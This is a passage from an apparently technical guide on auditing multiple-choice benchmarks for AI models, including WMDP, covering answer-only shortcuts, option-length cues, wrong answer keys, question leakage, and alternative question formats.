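Suppose a test has 400 well-written questions. A model answers 90 of the 100 easy ones and 90 of the 300 hard ones correctly, for a score of 45%. Other models then take the test seeing only the answer choices. They know the easy topics well enough to work out what 60 of the easy questions asked, and the evaluator removes those 60. If the tested model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same, it gets 36 of the remaining 40 easy questions and 90 of the 300 hard ones, and its score falls to 37%, even though none of the removed questions was flawed.

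The effect is larger for the models used to select the questions, because every question removed is one they got right. The selection method guaranteed that Llama 3.3's choices-only accuracy would fall, and it fell from 55% to 34%. A developer who used its own model, or a closely related one, to choose the robust questions would lower that model's score more than an unrelated model's, making it look safer by comparison.

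Evaluators who use a robust subset should therefore select it with models unrelated to the one they are testing. They should also report the score on the full test, because a low score on the subset is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Comparing two models on the same subset is more informative than either score alone, provided that neither was used to select the questions.

### Guessing from cues or working out the question

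A model that sees only the options can find the right answer in two ways. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only item to do with drinks. Or it might reason that the other three don't break down naturally, conclude that the missing question is about recycling, and pick the can. Only the second way uses the kind of knowledge that the question was meant to test.

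*BenchMarker* is a free set of programs that checks multiple-choice tests for flaws. To distinguish shortcuts from answers reached by inferring the question, it gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options, then prompts them to reason step by step and guess the missing question. Another language model checks whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The program reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and the guessed question doesn't match.

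Balepur and colleagues applied this to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 general benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% of the questions counted as shortcuts once the matching guesses were removed. Shortcuts made up 12% of the questions on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense whose wrong options a language model wrote.

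The judge, GPT-5, matched human labels on 82% of the 271 questions that people had also labelled. Calling every question sound would have matched 64%. Rates as low as 6% or 12% could therefore include many mistakes.

Across the audit's 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on the rest, and removing the questions with shortcuts didn't change the models' ranking. By contrast, removing questions with at least two writing errors, such as unclear wording, moved some models by up to two places. Shortcuts may still help, since the questions that have them might otherwise have been harder, but the equal averages are a reason not to discard every question that a model can answer without the stem.

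None of the 12 benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge, and the audit of WMDP's biology questions had no step for guessing the missing question, so the 405 questions mix both routes in unknown proportions. O'Brien and colleagues print four of them as examples. One asks what an influenza enzyme does, and each option describes a different activity. The correct answer is the longest and most detailed option, but it is also the only accurate description of the enzyme, so a model that knows some virology could choose it without seeing the question. The correct answer is the longest by only two characters in two of the other examples and isn't the longest in the last, so models evidently respond to more than length.

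### Cues that a length check misses

Exam writers keep lists of other clues. The clues below come from *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout from NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, and from a checklist in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of a Spanish medical exam. The examples are invented.

| Cue | Example | Visible in the options alone? |
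|---|---|---|
| A word in the question appears in only one option | "What does a barometer measure?" with "Barometric pressure" among the options | No |
| Only one option fits the grammar | "Glycerol is an …" followed by "alcohol", "metal", "salt" and "protein" | No |
| Two options form a pair | "It speeds up the reaction" and "It slows down the reaction" beside two unrelated options | Yes |
| The key shares the most parts with other options | "Sodium and chlorine", "Sodium and iodine", "Potassium and chlorine", "Calcium and oxygen" | Yes |
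| Distractors use absolute words | "It always dissolves" and "It never dissolves" | Yes |

The first two cues depend on the question, so a choices-only run can't detect them. For example, one question in WMDP's cybersecurity subset asks what the "-max_len" setting is for in LibFuzzer, a program that finds bugs in software by feeding it random data. All four options contain the word "maximum", but only the key mentions length. The key is also the shortest option, so a longest-option check would miss it too.

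In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) applied an unlearning method to Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained the model on other questions from the same field to see whether the deleted knowledge would return. Researchers normally treat a recovered score as proof that unlearning only hid the knowledge. Sondej and Yang suspected that some of the recovery on the cybersecurity questions came from better guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which retraining raised accuracy, and in 1 of the 7 others.

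With so few questions, this comparison can do little more than suggest a hypothesis. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang also took the hypothesis from the data they tested it on. They asked a language model what the recovered questions had in common, got the response that the correct answers were often the most detailed options, and then measured length on the same 28 questions. They had already excluded every question whose answer was 60 characters or longer, which probably removed many of the longest correct answers. A fair test would state the hypothesis first and use new questions.

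The key may also be easier to guess if it is a more common term than the distractors. Given the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, a guesser may choose Paris because it is by far the most written about and so the most familiar. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured this on university exams in biological psychology and immunology and on a public set of school science questions. For each question, they searched Wikipedia for passages related to the options, matched each passage to the option closest in meaning, and picked the option with the most passages. This method scored up to 9.0% above the random-guessing baseline without using the question. Distractors written by language models often showed a similar pattern, so having a model write new ones may not solve the problem.

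Kaitchup's *MMLU-Pro Has an Answer Leak (and It’s Just Whitespace)* reports that in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, some correct answers begin with a blank space that is invisible on the page. According to QuestionWell's *Item writing flaws contaminated one of the most widely used AI datasets*, picking the option with the space doubles the number of right answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry compared with random choice. The same post credits Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with finding that picking the longest option also beats chance across the benchmark's subjects. QuestionWell sells software that writes test questions, so it has an interest in such findings, but anyone with the public dataset can check them in minutes.

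### Running the checks

Four checks catch most of the ways length or wording can give the answer away, and the one that takes the least effort should come first. The figures below are invented for a model that took a test of 408 four-option chemistry questions.

The longest-option baseline is how often the longest option is the key, and it can be calculated without a model. The evaluator removes stray spaces and counts the characters in each option, giving half a point when two options tie for longest and one is the key. On 408 questions without a length cue, the result should fall between about 21% and 29%. If the key were the longest option in 150 of 408 questions, the baseline would be 36.8%, clearly above chance. The evaluator can score other simple rules in the same way, such as picking the shortest option or the one that shares the most words with the question.

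In a **choices-only run**, evaluators give several capable models the options without the question and tell them to make their best guess, since a chat model may otherwise reply that the question is missing. They use all four cyclic orders of the options, so that a preference for a letter isn't mistaken for a cue in the options. They then ask each model to reconstruct the question, and a person compares a sample of the reconstructions with the originals. A high choices-only score with mostly wrong reconstructions is a reason to repair the test. If most of the reconstructions are right, the options reveal the topic and the models have the relevant knowledge.

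Evaluators can group the questions by whether the correct answer is the longest, second-longest, third-longest or shortest option, then calculate accuracy in each group.

| Length of the key among the options | Questions | Accuracy with the question | Choices-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 150 | 80% | 58% |
| Second longest | 100 | 62% | 32% |
| Third longest | 88 | 57% | 25% |
| Shortest | 70 | 50% | 20% |
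| All | 408 | 65.4% | 38.0% |

Choices-only accuracy falls steadily as the key gets shorter, as expected if the model tends to pick long options. With the question included, the equally weighted average accuracy across the four groups is 62.2%, about 3 points below the actual score. This average is roughly what the model would score if the key were equally likely to have any length rank, assuming the groups are otherwise alike. If questions with long keys cover easier material, the gap may reflect that instead of the model's use of length.

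Rewriting the options to equal length can settle that doubt, because it compares the same question with and without the cue. The evaluator takes 100 of the 150 questions whose key is the longest option, then shortens the key or adds detail to the distractors until the four options are within about 10% of one another in length. A subject expert confirms that the key is still right and the distractors are still wrong. The evaluator then tests the model on both versions with the same settings.

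Suppose the model gets 80 of the original questions right and 70 of the rewritten ones, with 13 answers changing from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. If rewriting made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. If the same 10-point loss applied to all 150 questions, the model would have 15 fewer right answers and an adjusted score of 61.8%.

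Any rewording can change a model's answer when its top options were nearly tied, so the evaluator also needs a control group of another 50 or so questions, reworded without changing the relative length of their options. If accuracy falls by as much on these questions, the rewriting itself caused the drop, perhaps because the new wording is less clear.

Language models can draft the rewrites, but people should check them. Balepur and colleagues told three models which writing errors each TruthfulQA question contained and asked for corrected versions. GPT-5.2's rewrites reduced the share of questions with two or more errors from 97% to 64% but introduced a new error in 56% of questions. People who revise tests with automatic filters can also make one error less common and another more common. In GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, the share of questions with options of uneven length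 fell from 52% to 43%, but the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%.

Test writers can catch many of these cues before any model takes the test. *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark on military subjects, uses a language model to rate each draft question from 1 to 5. The instructions list length, specificity, copied wording and mismatched types of option as cues, and a question with minor cues gets a 3 and goes back for revision. But the rating model sees only one question at a time, and the correct answer can be the longest option in a single question without that being a flaw. The bias is visible only across the whole test, so the longest-option baseline is still worth running on the finished set.

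## Finding wrong answer keys, weak distractors and leaked questions

The answer key may have the wrong option marked as correct for some questions. A model that knows the subject then scores lower on those questions than a model that memorised the published answers.

### How wrong keys limit the score

Suppose 20 questions on a 400-question test have a wrong key. A model that answers every question correctly gets no credit for those 20, so it scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched at least 12 of the wrong keys, either by luck or because it had been exposed to them.

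For a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key. On the sound questions it scores k + (1 − k)/4. On the others it scores only (1 − k)/4, because the answers it knows earn nothing. Weighting the two by their shares gives

p = 1/4 + k × (3/4 − e)

| Answers the model knows | No wrong keys | 5% wrong keys | 33% wrong keys |
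|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 67% |

Wrong answer keys lower the best-informed model's score the most and don't change the average score of a model that guesses at random. They therefore shrink the score differences between models and can hide dangerous knowledge, which matters most when the test is meant to rule a capability out.

Ambiguous questions lower scores less than wrong answer keys do. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write questions about British public health guidance. Experts reviewed a random 800 and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid (95% interval 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, one distractor was as good as the key, so a well-informed model would still match the key about half the time. Harris and colleagues therefore put the highest meaningful score at about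 97% rather than 94.5%. The tested models averaged 60% on the invalid questions, which fits that estimate.

### What a recheck of MMLU found

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen annotators checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. They looked for each question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, used textbooks and official websites. The resulting set of 5,700 labelled questions is called MMLU-Redux.

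| Finding | Virology | College chemistry | Computer security | All of MMLU (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 43 | 75 | 97 | 93.5% |
| Wrong key | 33 | 21 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Unclear stem | 14 | 2 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Unclear options | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| No correct option | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Several correct options | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |

The overall error rate is 6.5%, but the rate in virology, one of the subjects closest to biological weapons, is 57%. Many of the wrong virology keys belong to easy questions, such as what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that a program misread the source textbook. In college chemistry, a similar program sometimes treated the second line of a question as option A and dropped option D. The virology rate is somewhat uncertain because agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67, compared with at least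 0.92 in college chemistry.

Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on the published virology questions, and between 86% and 93% when only the sound questions were counted. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. The rise in scores is much too large to be chance, but the change in rank means little, because on 43 questions the range from 86% to 93% is only 37 to 40 right answers.

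Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 52.4% on MMLU's virology questions, only a few points below what the best models could score with the same faulty answer keys, so its result is less mediocre than it looks.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the published keys. The explanation could be simpler. Of the flawed questions, 11 of the 18 in law and 9 of the 13 in logic had several correct options, so a model could match the key without having memorised it. Matching a key that is plainly wrong would be better evidence of memorisation.

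### Choosing which questions to recheck

Few evaluators can afford to have experts recheck a whole test, but they can start with the questions that capable models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions, had a person review every question that at most one model answered correctly. The review found two wrong answer keys. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review its 20 hardest questions and 20 others. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hardest questions and 5 of the others.

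This shortcut is biased because it finds wrong keys that differ from models' answers but misses those that match. Correcting only the keys it finds nearly always raises scores. Reviewing a random sample of questions as well gives an estimate of the overall error rate. If experts found 5 flawed questions in a random 100, the rate in the whole test would probably be between 2% and 11%.

Reviewers should also answer each question before they see its key. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) describes a recheck of LVBench, a set of questions about videos, in which reviewers did this. They changed the correct answer on 313 of 1,530 questions, along with many stems and distractors. After these changes, one system's score rose from 82.2% to 86.3% and another's from 84.1% to 84.9%, which reversed their order.

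Language models were poor at identifying flawed questions in 2024. Claude 3 Opus, with search results in its prompt, found 84% of the flawed questions in MMLU-Redux, but it also flagged so many sound ones that its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was only 28 out of 100. Newer models may well do better.

None of these reviews covered WMDP. According to Li and colleagues, at least two experts from different organisations checked each of its questions before release. These checks should have caught the kind of copying error that spoiled MMLU's virology section, but they don't establish WMDP's error rate.

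### How strongly the distractors compete

Weak distractors raise scores, unlike wrong answer keys, which lower them. On a four-option test, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 70% on average. If it can rule out one distractor on every question it doesn't know, its average rises to 73%, and if it can rule out two, to 80%.

Exam boards find weak distractors by counting how many students choose each one. A common guideline is that a distractor should attract at least 5% of them, except on very easy questions. Evaluators of language models seldom have thousands of test-takers, so Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use a model's option probabilities instead. They describe each question with two numbers. The confidence is the probability of the model's first choice. The normalised residual entropy measures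 how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options:

H = −(sum of q × log₂ q over the options not chosen) ÷ log₂(number of options − 1)

where q is an option's share of the remaining probability. H is 1 if the other options share it equally and 0 if one of them has all of it.

In the boiling-point question from the start, acetone had 69.6% of the probability, so the confidence is 0.696. The rest went to ethanol, water and glycerol:

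| Option | Share of the remainder, q | −q × log₂ q |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | 0.844 | 0.207 |
| Water | 0.114 | 0.357 |
| Glycerol | 0.042 | 0.192 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.756 by log₂ 3 (1.585) gives an H of 0.48. Ethanol is the only strong distractor, which fits the question's design.

A high H does not always mean that the distractors are effective. If a model gives its first choice 97% and each of the others 1%, H is exactly 1, even though every distractor gets almost no probability. When the model answers incorrectly, H also counts the keyed answer as one of the distractors.

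Song and Park calculated both numbers for 1,000 questions from each of four general benchmarks, using 4-bit copies of Qwen-2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B. The average H ranged from 0.49 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, to 0.57 on ARC. The models' values of H for individual questions were almost unrelated. On MMLU, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.028, where 0 means no relation. A low H on one question therefore mostly reflects the model rather than the question, and Song and Park use H only to compare whole benchmarks.

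Even that use looks unreliable. CommonsenseQA has five options, but one was removed to match the other tests. Restoring it raised Llama-3 8B's average H from 0.39 to 0.60, a bigger change than the difference between any two benchmarks.

### Replacing the distractors with city names

Song and Park look for faulty questions using distractor replacement, which they call "noise injection". They keep the stem and the key but replace the three distractors with unrelated city names such as Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. This should make the key obvious, so a question that models still get wrong may be faulty. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which they kept the distractors and replaced the key.

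| Benchmark | Original options | City names as distractors | "No Answer" in place of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 99.7% | 40.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 99.1% | 32.4% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 98.5% | 36.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 98.6% | 17.1% |

The jump on MMLU from 60.2% to 98.6% shows that these models can follow the format and that nearly all their mistakes depend on plausible distractors. It doesn't show that the models know nearly all the answers, because someone who has never heard of acetone would still choose it over Paris as a liquid with a low boiling point.

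Song and Park reviewed by hand the 30 questions that remained as failures across the four benchmarks. The method itself had caused 21 of these failures. In 15 of them, the task was to pick the exception, such as the item that is not part of an atom, so a city like Paris was also a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to be a plausible answer, such as Tokyo for a question about where to go to try blowfish.

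The remaining nine questions were worth checking. Three had wrong answer keys, including one that classed the destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic (living) factor in population growth. Three more had several plausible endings to a story. In another, a spreadsheet had turned the fraction 1/6 into "6-Jan".

If 1.4% of MMLU's keys are wrong, as Gema and colleagues estimate, a random 1,000 questions should contain about 14 wrong keys, but the method found only three. It probably misses most of them because, when a key is wrong, the true answer is among the distractors it removes. If the boiling-point question wrongly had ethanol as its key, the model would still choose ethanol over three cities, and the error would go undetected. The method catches a wrong key only when it is so implausible that a model chooses a city instead.

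A comparison with the expert labels supports the same conclusion. Of the MMLU questions in the experiment, 373 were also in MMLU-Redux, and experts had found flaws in 9 of those. Distractor replacement flagged 2 questions, both flawed, so its recall (the share of known flaws it found) was 22%. Adding a language model that looks for unclear stems and options raised the number of flags to 11, of which 4 were correct, and raised recall to 44%. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only nine flaws. Finding two of nine is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 3% to 60%.

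The method takes few resources, so it may be worth running to find formatting errors. It can't show that a test is sound, and the evidence for it comes from small models on general benchmarks, with no questions on hazardous knowledge. To find wrong answer keys, an evaluator will probably learn more by keeping the original distractors and listing the questions on which several strong models confidently choose the same option that the key marks wrong.

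### When no option is right

When "No Answer" replaces the correct option, it becomes the right choice because the other three options are still wrong. On MMLU, the models chose it 17.1% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing, and usually picked a distractor instead.

A multiple-choice test forces a choice, so the recorded answer shows only that the model ranked that option above the others. On a question about boiling points, a model may choose acetone because it has learned acetone's boiling point, or because it rates ethanol, water and glycerol as slightly less likely. If the models had used firm knowledge for every right answer on MMLU, they should have rejected all three distractors on about 60% of the questions.

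The result doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge. The prompt allowed only a single letter, which left no room to reason, and it included no warning that the right answer might be missing. Small models may also avoid an option that doesn't look like an answer. An evaluator could repeat the experiment on a capability test with a clear instruction and a larger model. Until then, it's clear that forced choice hides questions with no correct option, because the model still outputs a letter that looks like any other answer.

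### Leaked questions

WMDP's questions and answers have been public since March 2024, so any model trained on later web text may have seen them. A model that would otherwise score 60% would score 68% if it had memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions.

A model that learned a fact from a virology paper has the knowledge the test is meant to detect, while a model that memorised the test question may have learned only which option to pick.

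Some recent models have memorised questions from public tests. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four base models (models with no chat training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out its full text, all its options and the correct answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), 34.6% of GPQA (very hard science questions) and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA or GPQA and less than 0.1% of MMLU. The 20 benchmarks tested did not include WMDP.

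Qin and colleagues then counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This overcorrects, since a model could have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's adjusted score was 14.2%, well below what guessing would give. But only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked by this count, so ERNIE must have answered about 97% of those correctly. We can't tell from the score whether it knew the material or had seen those questions too.

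### Testing for leakage

Several other tests check a model's probabilities or replies for signs that it has memorized the questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes one based on the order of the questions and another that hides a distractor. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) covers two more, one based on the order of the options and the other on a shortened question.

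| Test | Sign of leakage | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model write on after its answer | It writes out other test questions | The questions follow a template |
| Compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders | The published order is more probable | Neighbouring questions share a topic |
| Compare all 24 orders of a question's options | The published order is the most probable | The options have a natural order, such as rising numbers |
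| Hide one distractor and ask for it | The model supplies its wording | The other options make it obvious |
| Show only about half of the question | The model still answers correctly | The options give the answer away |

The hidden-distractor test is particularly useful because it needs only text replies, and knowing the subject seldom helps anyone guess the exact wording of a wrong answer. The option-order test needs the model's probabilities and 24 passes per question. On WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, the published order would get the highest probability about 17 times by chance, so the evaluator should look for a count far above that.

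Finding no match is only weak evidence that the training data is clean, and Qin and colleagues point out that it is not proof. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that developers who delete exact copies of a test from their data can still leave paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions behind.

### Private and newly written questions

The most direct check for leakage is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets, because a model can't have memorised questions that nobody has published. WMDP cost about $50 a question, so 100 new ones might cost $5,000 or somewhat more.

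The new questions may be harder, so the evaluator also needs a model trained before March 2024 for comparison. Suppose the older model scores 55% on the public questions and 53% on the new ones, while the model under test scores 75% and 64%. The older model drops 2 points and the model under test drops 11, which suggests that leakage added about 9 points to the latter's public score. With only 100 new questions, each score on them has a margin of error of at least 9 points, so the evaluator would need to write more questions before treating this as a finding.

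*GIM* (2026), a new benchmark with a public and a private half, made a similar comparison for 47 model configurations. Scores on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public half. The same may not hold for WMDP, whose questions have had much longer to spread.

The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld from WMDP could serve the same purpose. Zephyr-7B, released before WMDP, did about equally well on the withheld and public questions. So if a recent model did much better on the public ones, leakage would be a likely reason.

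Keeping a test secret also causes problems. Outsiders found the errors in MMLU because they could read it, but they can't check the answer keys of a private test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that they can't see how the questions were chosen either, so a good result may reflect a favourable selection. Developers can still try many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out. The test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

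*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five forms of contamination and concludes that a private test set addresses only one of them. In a simulation of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that making them all private reduced score gaming on some but consistently increased it on three.

Newly written questions also need checking. Harris and colleagues could produce more than 14,000 because a language model wrote them, and they kept back about 4,000 as a possible private set. After an automatic filter had removed the worst questions, 5.5% of those left were still flawed. An evaluator with a private set can give a few outside experts access under a confidentiality agreement, have them answer the questions before seeing the answer keys, and publish the error rate they find.

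## Choosing between multiple choice and other question formats

An evaluator who writes new questions or rewrites old ones also has to choose a format. When a question gives four options, a model only has to recognise the right answer or eliminate the wrong ones. Other formats require it to recall the answer, or to combine several facts into a longer answer. The table shows how the boiling-point question might look in each format.

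| Format | Example | What the model has to do | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | Which of these four liquids boils at the lowest temperature? | Recognise the answer or eliminate the others | 25% |
| "None of the above" | Which boils below 60 °C: water, ethanol, glycerol or none of the above? | Reject every named liquid | 25% |
| Select all | Which of these five liquids boil below 90 °C? | Judge each option separately | About 3% |
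| Paired questions | The boiling-point question and another one, answered together | Answer two questions in one reply | 6% for both |
| Cloze | "The boiling point of acetone is", followed by each of four temperatures in turn | Give the right wording the highest probability | 25% |
| Short open answer | At what temperature does acetone boil? | Recall the answer | Close to 0 |
| Long open answer | How would you separate acetone from water? | Compose an answer from several facts | Close to 0 |

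A model can score lower in a harder format even when its knowledge is the same, so an evaluator needs to know how much the format alone changes the score before switching formats.

### More options

With N options, a blind guess has a 1/N chance of being right, so adding options makes a lucky guess less likely. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100 sentences. They used 30 sentences with errors and ran 1,000 trials for each one at each list length, drawing new correct sentences and randomizing the order each time. The table shows results for the harder of their two versions of the test.

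| Model | 4 options | 100 options | 4 options, corrected for guessing | 100 options, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

Correcting for guessing changes these scores by only a few points, so luck explains little of the fall. Lee and Son conclude that scores with few options can overstate what a model can do. But a longer list also requires more correct judgments. Suppose a model wrongly suspects one correct sentence in every 100. With the same knowledge of spelling, it will accept all three correct sentences in a list of four 97% of the time (0.99³), but all 99 correct sentences in a list of 100 only 37% of the time.

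Long lists can also make order bias worse. With 100 options, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first 20 in 71% of trials and EXAONE in 64%, although the target was among them only about 20% of the time. To check whether prompt length was the cause, Lee and Son added irrelevant text. They consider length a secondary cause for the Gemini models and A.X, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied by up to 14 points depending on the kind of text they added.

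Few chemistry questions have 99 believable wrong answers, so an evaluator may add unrelated ones. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, added city names as wrong options to WMDP's biology questions. Increasing the number of options from four to ten lowered five models' scores by 9% to 13% of their original values, and increasing it to 26 lowered them by 11% to 17%. A model that scored 80% with four options would score about 70–73% with ten.

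Adding options to a multiple-choice question is useful only if they are plausible. Suppose a biology question has ten options and six are cities, such as Delhi. Nobody who understands the question would choose a city, so those six options don't test any more biology. They also make the usual correction for guessing inaccurate, because it assumes a 10% chance of guessing correctly, while a model that rules out the cities has a 25% chance.

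### "None of the above"

If an evaluator replaces acetone with "none of the above" in the original boiling-point question, ethanol becomes the right answer because it now has the lowest boiling point on the list. The replacement works only when the other options are wrong regardless of what else is on the list, as in the version about liquids that boil below 60 °C.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) automated the change in *WiCkeD*. Their program replaces one randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which becomes the right answer if the program removed the correct option. A second program finds questions that ask for the best of several options, about 20% of MMLU, and leaves them unchanged. Elhady and colleagues tested 18 open models on several benchmarks, with five worked examples in the prompt and five random versions of each benchmark. The average score fell from 70.8% to 58.5%,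 and larger models lost about as much as smaller ones.

If the program altered every question on a four-option test, a model that never chose "None of the above" would lose about a quarter of its right answers. Its score would fall from 70.8% to about 53%, or slightly higher because the other questions would have one distractor fewer. The program left some questions unchanged and some benchmarks have more than four options, so such a model would actually have scored somewhat higher, closer to 58.5%. The tested models may therefore have done little better than if they had ignored the new option.

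Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. On MMLU and similar tests, the average loss was 5.2 points with reasoning and 5.6 without. With reasoning, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 14B lost 1.4 points, GPT-4o lost 3.9, and GPT-4o mini lost 8.2.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 models MMLU questions in which "None of the above" replaced either a wrong option or the correct answer. Scores changed little when it replaced a wrong option, but in most cases they fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The loss was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and find that it is not among the options.

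Some of this loss may come from unsuitable questions. GPT-4o chose which questions to alter, and people agreed with its choices on only 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions. Tam and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.82 after correcting for chance, but this correction can't raise agreement, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

The wording of the option also matters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% with "None of the above" and 13.4% with "Answer not found". *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers the plausible explanation that models compare the options with one another without checking whether any is correct. This would also explain Song and Park's finding that models seldom chose "No Answer" when it was right.

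A model that fails a multiple-choice test with a "none of the above" option may still know the subject, so the format is a poor choice for ruling out a dangerous capability. It is better suited to checking a claim that a model has firm knowledge. The evaluator should then report separate scores for questions where "none of the above" is right and questions where it is wrong, because a model that always chooses it would get a perfect score on the first group.

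### Selecting all the correct options

Suppose a model must select every liquid that boils below 90 °C from a list of water, ethanol, acetone, glycerol and methanol. The answer is ethanol, acetone and methanol. Each option can be in or out of the selection, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. If the prompt says that at least one option is correct, selecting nothing is ruled out, and a random choice among the remaining 31 selections has a 3.2% chance of being right. If the prompt says that exactly three are correct, there are only 10 possible selections and the chance rises to 10%.

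All-or-nothing marking also lowers the score of a model that knows most of the material. If a model judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Marking each option separately avoids this, but random guessing then scores 50% on average.

*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, compared questions that have one correct option with questions that have several, at one of its difficulty levels. The average score was 69.5% with one correct option and 52.4% with several. Some of this 17-point gap reflects the lower chance of guessing correctly, and the rest could come from having to judge every option.

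*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found a smaller gap between formats on questions about Scrum, a project management method. Models averaged 94.5% on single-answer questions, 88.2% on select-all questions and 87.5% on true/false questions. Each format had a different set of only 32 questions. The true/false average was the lowest even though guessing earns 50% on that format, so the sets may have differed in difficulty.

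Many exams use options that combine numbered statements, such as "1 and 3" or "2, 3 and 4". Someone who knows only that statement 2 is false can eliminate every combination that includes it. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) prevents this by making the model list the correct statements itself.

The program that reads the answers also needs to change. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of select-all questions, describes a model that replied "A. Wheat, C. Grain" where the program expected "AC". A program that looks for one letter would record only part of that answer. The prompt should therefore specify an exact format for the reply.

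### Paired questions

Ivanov and Volkov also gave eight models WMDP's biology questions two at a time. In one version, the model replied with only two digits, one for each question. In another, it chose from 16 combinations of the two answers. They calculated the losses per question because scoring each pair as a whole would lower scores even if the models did just as well on each question. A model that gets 85% of single questions right would get both right in only about 72% of pairs. The table shows the loss for five of the models as a share of their original score.

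| Model | Loss with two separate answers | Loss with 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 1.2% | 11.3% |

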